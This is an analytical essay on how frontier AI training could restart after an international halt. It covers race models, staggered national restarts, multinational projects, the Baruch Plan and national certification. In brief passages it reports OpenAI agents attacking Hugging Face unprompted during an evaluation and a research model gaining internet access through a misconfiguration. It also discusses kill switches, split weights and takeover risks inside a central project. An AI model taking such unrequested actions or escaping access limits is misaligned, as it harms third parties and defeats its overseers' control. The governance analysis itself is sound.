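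*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart but may cut corners when they learn they are close, so openness can raise or lower the risk. Races in which a small lead makes victory much more likely are also generally at least as dangerous as races in which it doesn't.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that react to each other over time and can stop developing but never restart. A firm whose rival is not advancing should stop once the rate of disaster reaches the percentage rate at which further development would raise its profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep racing until disaster. Finding out faster can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because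 each may wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and restart, which makes its model closer to a halt. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, between zero and the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster could occur whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety. In the paper's "pacing strategy", the firm behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

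They construct this strategy for cases where racing from the safety level carries an effective rate of disaster of at least

(1 − g)(α − β),

where α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they advance together at full speed. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is 10% a year. If safety research moves at 80% of full speed, it falls to 4%. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

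Risk in this model depends only on the leader's capability, so a firm that catches up adds no risk. If the same is true of countries, that is a reason to let the laggard resume first, until it reaches the leader's old level. The reason is weaker if the laggard guards its AI systems badly, since thieves could misuse a system even if it isn't the best in the world. Both models describe firms that maximise profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

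### Why announcing an order could provoke a crisis

A country scheduled to resume second may prefer a confrontation now because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100 and would each get 50 today. If A resumes first, B expects to be so much weaker in a year that it could keep only 30. A confrontation today would reduce each side's share by 10, leaving B with 40, so B prefers it to waiting.

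A would also rather avoid the confrontation and could promise to leave B with 45. But once A is stronger, B can't force it to give more than 30. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because both sides would accept the bargain but the side that grows stronger can't bind itself to keep it. A could solve it by giving B something valuable before resuming, or by accepting a head start so short that B's share never falls below 40.

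Bauschard applies this reasoning to an American lead, which he thinks Beijing could see as leaving it little time to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became lasting. With an announced schedule, they would know exactly how long they had. They would also know when their own turn came, which they wouldn't in an open race, so a short, fixed delay would probably alarm them less than an indefinite one.

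A country could disrupt a rival's AI project without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries hold back because each can threaten to sabotage the others' AI projects. MIRI's governance team examines a similar scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and considers its stability uncertain. Each country must be able to see what its rivals are doing and damage their projects. Security therefore has to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still allowing rival governments to spy on and sabotage the project.

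During a halt, B could use such a threat to demand a common date. Inspections would help B, because it could use the register of declared data centres as a list of targets. The threat would be most useful before A restarted, because A could later use its new systems to defend the sites. B would therefore have another reason to act early, and A would have a reason to strengthen its defences before its restart date. B might take those preparations as a sign that A intended to exploit its lead.

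### The advantages of going second

A country that resumes later can copy what worked and avoid some of what failed. Current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models suggest copying helps a lot. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow American work. WPXI reports that Amodei says American companies rarely lead by more than six to twelve months.

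The difference in hardware is much larger. Kumari cites a White House figure that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's total computing capacity will be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another, which it calls "drafting". One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Developers can also adopt efficiency gains that others have proved, buy similar training material at a lower price, read published research, or benefit from spying. If drafting halved a head start after a halt, as it seems to halve the current gap, a six-month lead would shrink to three months and the factor of 2.8 would fall to about 1.7.

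During a halt, B could study A's methods but couldn't train a frontier model with them until its own resumption date. It would also learn less if A kept its new models private. According to ChinaTalk, if following American work is worth six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of material to learn from. Better security would also reduce what B could learn. Anthropic has moved its most sensitive training to restricted computing clusters to make theft harder, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

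The second country can also learn from accidents, provided they are small enough to survive. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the failure had been its own. But in the race models, a disaster ends the game for everyone. Going second does not protect a country from such a disaster, and preventing one is the main reason for a halt.

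### Amodei's case for keeping the lead

Amodei wants to slow frontier development without giving up the American lead. His September essay sets out three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. But according to Bauschard, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects.

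The lead therefore gives the leading country time to work on safety, and Amodei wants to increase it. According to Kumari, he supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, measures against smuggling, and better protection of models, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* supports him by finding that, when capabilities are known, the leader takes more care if its lead is large.

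In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If an international halt happened anyway, his argument would favour letting democracies resume before China. Kumari reports that he thinks an agreement with China needs either strong verification or terms so limited that a breach wouldn't give the cheater an existential military advantage. That condition would limit the length of any head start in a resumption schedule, including an American one.

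Chinese critics see the plan as a way to hold China back. The state-run Global Times called it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Fudan University analysed an earlier call by Anthropic, in June, for a coordinated pause. It noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before, and reported analysts' view that a pause would raise barriers for new companies and extend Anthropic's advantage. It also doubted that anyone could verify a pause in private data centres. If the Chinese government shared these objections, it would treat a later resumption date for China as proof that the plan was meant to hold the country back.

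The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. It adds that American officials make any agreement less rational for the country behind when they say the winner takes everything. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China would negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that companies have promoted the idea of a race in order to win contracts and avoid regulation, and that this idea may misrepresent China's aims.

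Others accept Amodei's goal but think the American lead is more secure than he does. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could limit its companies' computing power or delay releases without an agreement, and would probably stay ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if China had to advance the frontier with no one to follow. If they are right, the United States would lose less by resuming on a common date, or even slightly later, than its officials fear.

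### What the company pauses of 2026 show

Several AI companies paused some work in 2026 while their rivals continued. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a faulty setting. On 1 October it resumed using its frontier models internally and training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Singh, reporting for Reuters, dates the incident to 2 September, but Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most about four weeks, or eleven days if the later date is right. With a four-month doubling time, four weeks would give a rival an advantage of about 18%, and eleven days about 6%.

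Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but this is weak evidence that it exploited OpenAI's pause, since the model must have been nearly finished when the pause began. OpenAI used the pause to tighten security and bar internet access during frontier training, yet evaluators from METR and Redwood Research later found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. A developer that chooses its own restart date may therefore resume before the problem is solved.

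On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety work fell short. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of his estimate of the American lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell during the delay. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. At the start of December, it was too early to know whether rivals would use the six weeks to get ahead.

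An earlier delay gives a better idea of how much of a lead waiting can lose. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is the company's own and concerns American competitors that were already close behind. A government facing a rival with far fewer chips might lose less in four months, but it would also have to consider military risks that a company can leave to others.

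## Resuming first inside one multinational project

A head start would worry governments less if they all shared it. In the second basic order, a single multinational project trains AI above the ceiling first and shares the results. Other developers follow if the project finds a safe way to proceed.

### An exclusive laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a laboratory with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside the laboratory, the same threshold as the main limit in the MIRI draft. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, since they already track the size of their customers' runs. Members would lower the limit as methods improved and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out.

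The laboratory would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and look for designs that people can understand and whose limits they can prove. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the first ones safe. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence yet that such designs would work. The laboratory would produce narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, before general-purpose systems, because it could give these tools to every member at almost no extra cost.

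One of the three also drafted a treaty that describes how the monopoly could end. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an international agency does the research and may lift the cap once it has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. This condition tests the agency, which might meet it long before a company or a national programme could, because its laboratory would have an isolated network, years of practice and no competitors. If the agency then lifted the cap for everyone, untested developers could start training too, so the move from the project to national training would need a separate test.

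### CERN and Intelsat as models

People often call a joint project of this kind a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members share its machines and contribute in proportion to their means. States could split the cost of an AI project the same way, but CERN's example doesn't show how they would keep a monopoly. CERN doesn't need a ban on rival colliders, because few governments could pay for one. By contrast, several companies could afford a leading AI training run, which *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts at about $500 million in 2025. A CERN for AI would therefore be one more competitor unless the halt continued for everybody else.

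Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a different precedent, partly because companies will probably use AGI more for commerce than for science. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and its share could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes.

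The United States at first held a majority of the votes in Intelsat, under terms that the members had to renegotiate. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%, ended an American company's management of the system, and made it easier for members to set up separate systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellites for over a decade before regional systems and fibre-optic cables took much of its business.

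The United States kept its promise in this case, and the monopoly gave way to competition without a crisis. But satellites did not make the United States strong enough to ignore its partners. A project that built AGI might make whichever member controlled it that strong, and a promise to renegotiate afterwards would then face the commitment problem described earlier.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that respected the limits would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

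With 52%, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block it. Companies may buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought all of the 23%, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree, which the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out.

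The Oxford blueprint from Abecassis and colleagues is instead a plan to build a third competitor to the United States and China. "Bridge powers", countries with strong research and some computing power but too little to keep up with those two alone, would pool their chips, data and researchers. In October 2025, the clusters that Abecassis and colleagues count had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together.

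| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Powerful states such as the US and China with a first coalition, then open to all | The US and eight allies as founders; others, including China, may buy in | Middle powers |
| Site | One neutral place, such as Singapore, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Founding countries, with half the computing power in the US | A few core sites, fewer than there are members |
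| Who owns the weights | Not specified | The project, with encrypted parts held by each founder | For the founders to decide |
| Access to results | All members share the benefits after safety checks | Members share profits; cooperating outsiders get some profit and paid access | Members, perhaps in proportion to what they contribute |
| Path to wider release | An agency lifts the limit on evidence of safety, in Miotti's treaty | A new agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | None, as other developers continue throughout |

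The three also differ in how much they forbid. Forethought's plan allows training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP outside the project, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Members could go higher if the project approved and could verify that the new system couldn't automate much of AI research. The blueprint forbids nothing. It would fit a staggered resumption only if the United States and China agreed to wait while the bridge powers caught up. By the reasoning in the pacing model above, this catching up would add little risk until the bridge powers reached the old frontier, but the two leading states would be holding back so that other countries could become independent of them.

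### Racing, inspection and smaller steps

Supporters expect a single project to be safer because it would have nobody to race. *Taking control* (2023) argues that a worldwide limit on computation would let MAGIC study powerful systems without pressure to race. This agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which more teams mean less safety, but the argument holds only if every capable country has joined the project or verifiably stopped. Forethought concedes that its coalition is less likely to include China than a United Nations project would be, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The coalition would also pay for training runs three or ten times as large as developers would otherwise carry out, to get far enough ahead to slow down later, and Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI. Forethought did not write the plan for the end of a halt, and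 if a project used it then, outsiders would see that project as the largest competitor in a race.

A monopoly should also make breaches easier to recognise. Bernard Baruch, an American financier and presidential adviser, made this argument in 1946 when he proposed a world monopoly on dangerous atomic work (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). If only one agency may do such work, inspectors know that anyone else doing it is breaking the rules. With AI, though, inspectors would still have to watch every national data centre, because a halt like MIRI's leaves chips there to run existing models. They would also have to inspect the project's own data centre, or nine or more if the project spreads its data centres among the founders.

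The best reason for a single project is that it could take smaller steps. Rivals who resume on the same day have a reason to use the whole overhang at once, whereas a project without rivals could make each run twice the size of the last and test each model before training the next. Covering the 56-fold jump in the earlier example would take six doublings, because 2^5.8 is about 56.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety framework set the most cautious testing interval, every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, which would mean three steps here, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The paper also proposes safeguards for a project run by the US government. Technical staff could pause work in an emergency, developers would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting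 it, and a board of experts could refuse permission to train a model. Congress would give that board its legal authority. A multinational board would have no legislature above it, and member governments could ignore it unless the treaty made its decisions binding.

Small steps don't guarantee fast progress on safety. Hausenloy and colleagues think many separate groups would probably learn faster than one central laboratory. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own research, though this would somewhat weaken security and control.

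### Leaks and returning staff

Members will expect to learn something from a project they pay for. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. An AI project that did the same would give every member the methods needed for a national programme, which would add to the overhang.

Safety research can leak in this way too. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that makes a smaller opaque model, which is easier to control, as capable as a larger one. The same technique would make the largest models outside the laboratory much more powerful if it were applied to them. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have the laboratory vet its research before sharing it, even with members. Some members would then be helping to enforce the ban without being able to see the laboratory's scientific results.

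Researchers are harder to control than documents. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents, and much of that knowledge leaves with the staff. MAGIC's researchers would pass background checks, work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty. Non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar projects later. But a researcher's home government would usually have to enforce those clauses, and it may be the future employer, since a government preparing for its own restart would want its researchers back.

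The damage a returning researcher could do depends on the compute ceiling in their home country. If the project's methods tripled in efficiency each year for two years, a member that obtained them could use a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP to match one that previously took 9×10^24. To cancel the gain, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.1×10^23. Hausenloy and colleagues do plan to lower their limit over time, but the parties would need to know which secrets had leaked, or assume that all of them had. A member with many chips would also gain more from the same leak than a member with few.

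### Power inside the project

While everyone else is halted, no outside AI can match the project's. This removes the race, but it also leaves no rival to counter a government or small group that takes the project over. Finke expects that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies, though it prefers such a project to one run by the United States alone. It argues that each member of a coalition would fear the others and insist on checks, and that few democratic leaders want to be dictators.

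The checks it proposes are mostly aimed at the United States, which would host half of the computing power. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could put the parts together. Rules on the model's behaviour should prevent it from being loyal to one country or person.

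These measures would work best before a takeover began. A model has to use its weights while it runs, so splitting them protects stored copies better than running ones. A host that had already copied the weights could also run them in another data centre. If any founder can use the switches alone, a single country such as New Zealand can stop the project whenever it likes, but requiring several founders to agree gives the host more time to disconnect the switches.

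Hastings-Woodhouse proposes preparing for an internal power grab with a division that plans responses, protected channels for dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A multinational staff might make a power grab harder to hide, because some of them would report to other governments, but they could also pass secrets to their home countries. Members can reduce leaks by limiting who sees the work, or make a takeover harder by letting more people watch it, but no design does both fully.

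### A state that stays out

The project also has to exist before training can resume inside it. Scher and colleagues suggest making such a project a condition for lifting the limits. Finke warns that if the agreement does this and requires a particular state to take part, that state gains considerable influence over whether the agreement stays in force. It could block resumption by staying out, either because it was behind and wanted time to build chips or because it hoped for a larger share of the votes. The condition could then remain unmet long after the danger had passed. Finke adds that most governments wouldn't normally want to create a body that might outgrow them.

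If the agreement names no required member, no single country can block the project by refusing to join. But an American-led coalition could then meet the condition without China and gain the head start that the design was supposed to prevent, and China could respond by leaving the halt. Making a country a required member is therefore worth the veto it gives that country when the halt would collapse without that country anyway, which is true of the United States and China and of few others.

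Forethought thinks the United States would have reasons to join a project it could otherwise run alone: cheaper development, foreign researchers and first claim on advanced chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold the machines needed to make those chips. These incentives work among allies, but Forethought doesn't propose China as a founder because it presumes the United States would refuse.

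### The Baruch Plan

Governments have negotiated over a monopoly of this kind before. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The American plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report that March, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. When Bernard Baruch presented the plan on 14 June, he kept the idea of an international authority but demanded swift penalties that no country could veto.

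The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that could produce dangerous quantities of bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still operate research reactors and do other safer work under licence. Baruch wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic science, because otherwise it might not recognise a secret bomb project. He also wanted its plants spread around the world. He estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant could do it in 12 months. A government that seized an AI project's data centre might need only days to put it to use, since the chips and models would already work.

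The Americans wanted states first to agree on a control system, put it into operation and set the punishments for violations. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority all its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. The treaty was to define the stages, but Baruch gave no dates and did not say what would make a control system "adequate".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a text that put disarmament first, which the UN published as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). According to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand), countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Gromyko argued that the secret would spread to many countries anyway.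 In another newspaper report, *Soviet’s Proposal* (Papers Past), he asks why anyone should go on stockpiling bombs if all agreed to use atomic energy only for peace.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and handed over control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Gromyko thought the Americans exaggerated the value of inspection and wanted the Security Council, where his country had a veto, to decide on sanctions, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. According to a record held by the National Library of New Zealand, another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, later objected that the authority would be a trust "dominated by the United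 States" through a dependable majority of votes. A Chinese diplomat could raise the same objection to a project in which the United States held 52%.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to a summary hosted by the non-profit ICAAD. Gromyko had again asked for an early ban, but the approved report made the ban part of a wider control treaty, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote was not binding, because the commission could only make recommendations and the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a 2026 blog post. The commission dissolved in 1952, and the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

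A better order might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and concluded that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The quotation is from the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suspects that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

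An AI project that followed a working halt would start from a better position than the Baruch Plan did. Both sides would already have stopped frontier training, and inspectors would know where most of the chips were. The leading states would still have to decide who transferred chips to the project first. They could avoid the dispute that Baruch faced by each transferring the same percentage at the same time. But with the chip shares Plan A assumes, the United States would give up ten chips for every one China gave up and would still have ten times as many left, so either government could call the exchange unfair.

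## Letting each country resume when it qualifies

Under the third basic order, each country resumes frontier training once an assessor confirms that it has met a published list of conditions. It does not have to wait for its rivals or for a joint laboratory.

### What a country would have to show

The assessor would judge countries, even though companies do most of the training. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of firms or projects. National regulators would regulate the companies, and the organisation would check the regulators. International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already work this way. They monitor whether countries adopt good rules and sometimes whether those rules are enforced, according to *International Institutions for Advanced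 AI* (2023). Certifying countries would protect trade secrets, because foreign officials would stay out of the laboratories. But rival countries would have to trust each other's regulators, so after a halt they would probably demand foreign inspectors too. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could qualify based on its companies while its military trained models outside the scheme.

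The first thing to establish is a full account of the country's chips, since every other check depends on knowing where training could take place. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would combine a global registry with records of each chip's movements and identity checks on buyers. Inspectors can test such a register by sampling. If 1% of the racks in a country's data centres don't hold what the register lists, a random check of 300 racks will find at least one discrepancy with a probability of

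1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This works equally well in large and small countries, but it can't find unregistered chips. The AI Futures Project expects tracing to miss 1.5% of chips. That share of the Chinese clusters counted in October 2025 would be about 3,500 H100s, which could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in three or four days at full speed. Assessors would therefore also have to compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and ask the country to explain any gap.

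The country would also need a law that requires a licence for each large run and punishes anyone who trains without one. A fine deters only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If an illegal run is worth $2 billion to a company and inspectors would detect it one time in four, the fine has to be above $8 billion, so confiscating the company's chips may be a more believable penalty. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, see a similar weakness in private contracts, since a developer can break one and pay. Passing a law is also little evidence that the country will enforce it. During a halt, a regulator would have no frontier runs to refuse, but it could build a record on medium-sized runs, for which the MIRI draft already requires approval.

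Inspectors in the data centres would check that the chips were doing only the licensed work, for instance by comparing the computation used with what the approved run needed. Mechanisms in the chips could help, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a domestic regulator and a treaty body need different things from them. A regulator can usually assume that its own government wants accurate records, but a treaty body has to allow for a government that helps its companies falsify them.

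Security against theft matters to every other country, because a stolen model lets the thief skip the qualification process. Alaga and Schuett think that containing a dangerous model might one day require military-grade security that can withstand a hostile state. Assessors could hire a team to attempt a theft and could check specific barriers, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but would need three months at one megabit a second. The slower speed gives guards time to notice, though it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a disk.

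Before each run, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. The country would have to show that it has people able to reject a bad safety case. A safety case for training is difficult to write because the model doesn't exist yet, so the argument has to rely on smaller models and on points during the run at which the developer will stop and test. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. A treaty proposed by the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, which would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development, would add audits of security and company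 governance to audits of the models.

The last item is incident reporting. Developers would have to report accidents, thefts and unexpected behaviour within a set time, and the country would have to pass the reports on. Assessors could compare these reports with what inspectors find for themselves. If inspectors find ten incidents and the companies had already reported eight of them, the companies are probably reporting about 80% of incidents, and a total of 40 reports would suggest around 50 incidents. Assessors shouldn't score a country by the number of reports alone, since a country whose companies hide every incident would get the best score.

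### Conditions that no country can meet alone

A government can do everything on this list by itself, but it can't decide whether anyone has found a reliable alignment method or whether scientists agree that one works. Scher and colleagues quote a public statement from late 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Every country would meet a condition like this at the same time, so it can't determine which country resumes first.

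If country *i* finishes its own preparations at time t_i, and the world-level condition comes true at time *w*, then the country can restart at

T_i = max(t_i, w).

Suppose A needs one year to prepare and B needs three.

| World-level condition comes true | A restarts | B restarts | A's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| After 2 years | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
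| After 5 years | Year 5 | Year 5 | None |

No country can resume before the world-level condition is met, so the individual conditions delay only the countries that are still unready by then. If alignment takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might, any government that wants to resume will have had time to prepare, and letting each country resume when it qualifies will produce much the same result as setting a common date. Head starts become large when the world-level condition is easy to meet or missing. A government that expects to qualify early therefore has a reason to argue for only individual conditions, even if the real danger is something that no country yet understands.

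One country's laboratory might discover the alignment method required for resumption and keep it secret. That country could then claim that it alone had met the condition, and accepting the claim would reward countries for hiding safety research from each other. The parties could avoid this by counting the method only after it is published. They could then ask each country to show that it applies the method properly, which a country can do alone.

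### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett had to choose between individual and collective restart in 2023, when they designed a scheme for companies to pause AI work. Under their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. The first developer finds out why the model failed, perhaps with an auditor's help, and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the developers reach a safety threshold.

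The scheme has four versions, which differ in who decides when to restart. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself. In the second, developers who have signed a contract decide together. In the third, an auditor hired by all the developers decides, and in the fourth, a government regulator does. Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least because nobody can enforce it and a single developer that doesn't take part might cause severe harm.

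Without a law or a commitment, the other developers will probably want to resume before the one whose model failed. This discourages companies from testing thoroughly and reporting what they find, because a company that does so may restart last. The same would happen among countries if a reported danger delayed only the country that reported it. A collective restart removes this penalty, but it lets the developer with the hardest problem delay everyone. Companies that vote on when to resume may also break competition law, but governments acting under a treaty wouldn't have this problem.

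Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. Suppose a score of 50 on a test of dangerous capabilities triggers a pause, and the model's score varies by five points between attempts. If a score of 49 were enough to resume, a developer could repeat the test until it got a lucky result. Requiring a score of 35 or lower on new questions would prevent that.

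OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 most resembled the voluntary version.

### Effort and its reward

The main argument for letting each country resume when it qualifies is that this rewards effort. Suppose four countries need one, two, three and six years to prepare. If all must wait for the slowest, the first gains nothing by finishing in six months, and only the last can bring the date forward. If each resumes when it qualifies, a country that prepares six months faster restarts six months sooner, and the other three don't wait years for the slowest. A country that expects to restart late can also shorten its wait through its own work, which it can't do under a fixed schedule. That should make a later start easier to accept. Governments have tried something similar in other fields, such as the partial reopening of the ivory trade.

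Countries need not fall behind just because they have too few inspectors. Trager and colleagues propose that the international organisation monitor companies directly for any state that asks, so that poorer countries can share the cost.

A country that prepares well and qualifies early gets a head start over its rivals. Countries therefore race to qualify instead of racing to train, which is an improvement only if qualifying makes a country safer.

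### Harm that crosses borders

A failed run could hurt people far from the country that approved it. Trager and colleagues point out that many models are available to anyone online, that thieves might copy a closed one, and that an attacker could release a biological agent far from where an AI system designed it. A country that would suffer a fifth of the damage, and weighs only that fifth against its own gain, will accept five times the risk it would accept if it counted everyone's losses. The countries exposed to the risk therefore have a claim to help set the standard, even if they never intend to train a frontier model.

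The total risk also grows with the number of countries that qualify. Suppose each qualified country has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The world's annual risk is then 2% with one such country, about 10% with five, and about 18% with ten. Keeping the total at 2% with ten countries would require each to cut its own risk to about 0.2%. A standard that is strict enough for the first country may therefore be too lax once the tenth has qualified, and the parties would have to tighten it for everyone, including countries already training. If they tightened it only for newcomers, the early countries would be held to a looser standard just because they qualified first.

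This objection applies even more strongly to a common date without checks, which would expose the world to every country's failures at once. It favours a single project, which would do fewer training runs.

### Companies that move

Once one country resumes training, companies elsewhere have a strong reason to go there. Researchers can move quickly, and a company can rent chips there without moving its own. A new data centre may not take long to build either, since Finke based a four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A country a year from qualifying could lose its best laboratories in the meantime, and its government would come under pressure to lower its standards or leave the halt. No country has been the only one allowed to train frontier AI, so nobody knows how many companies would move.

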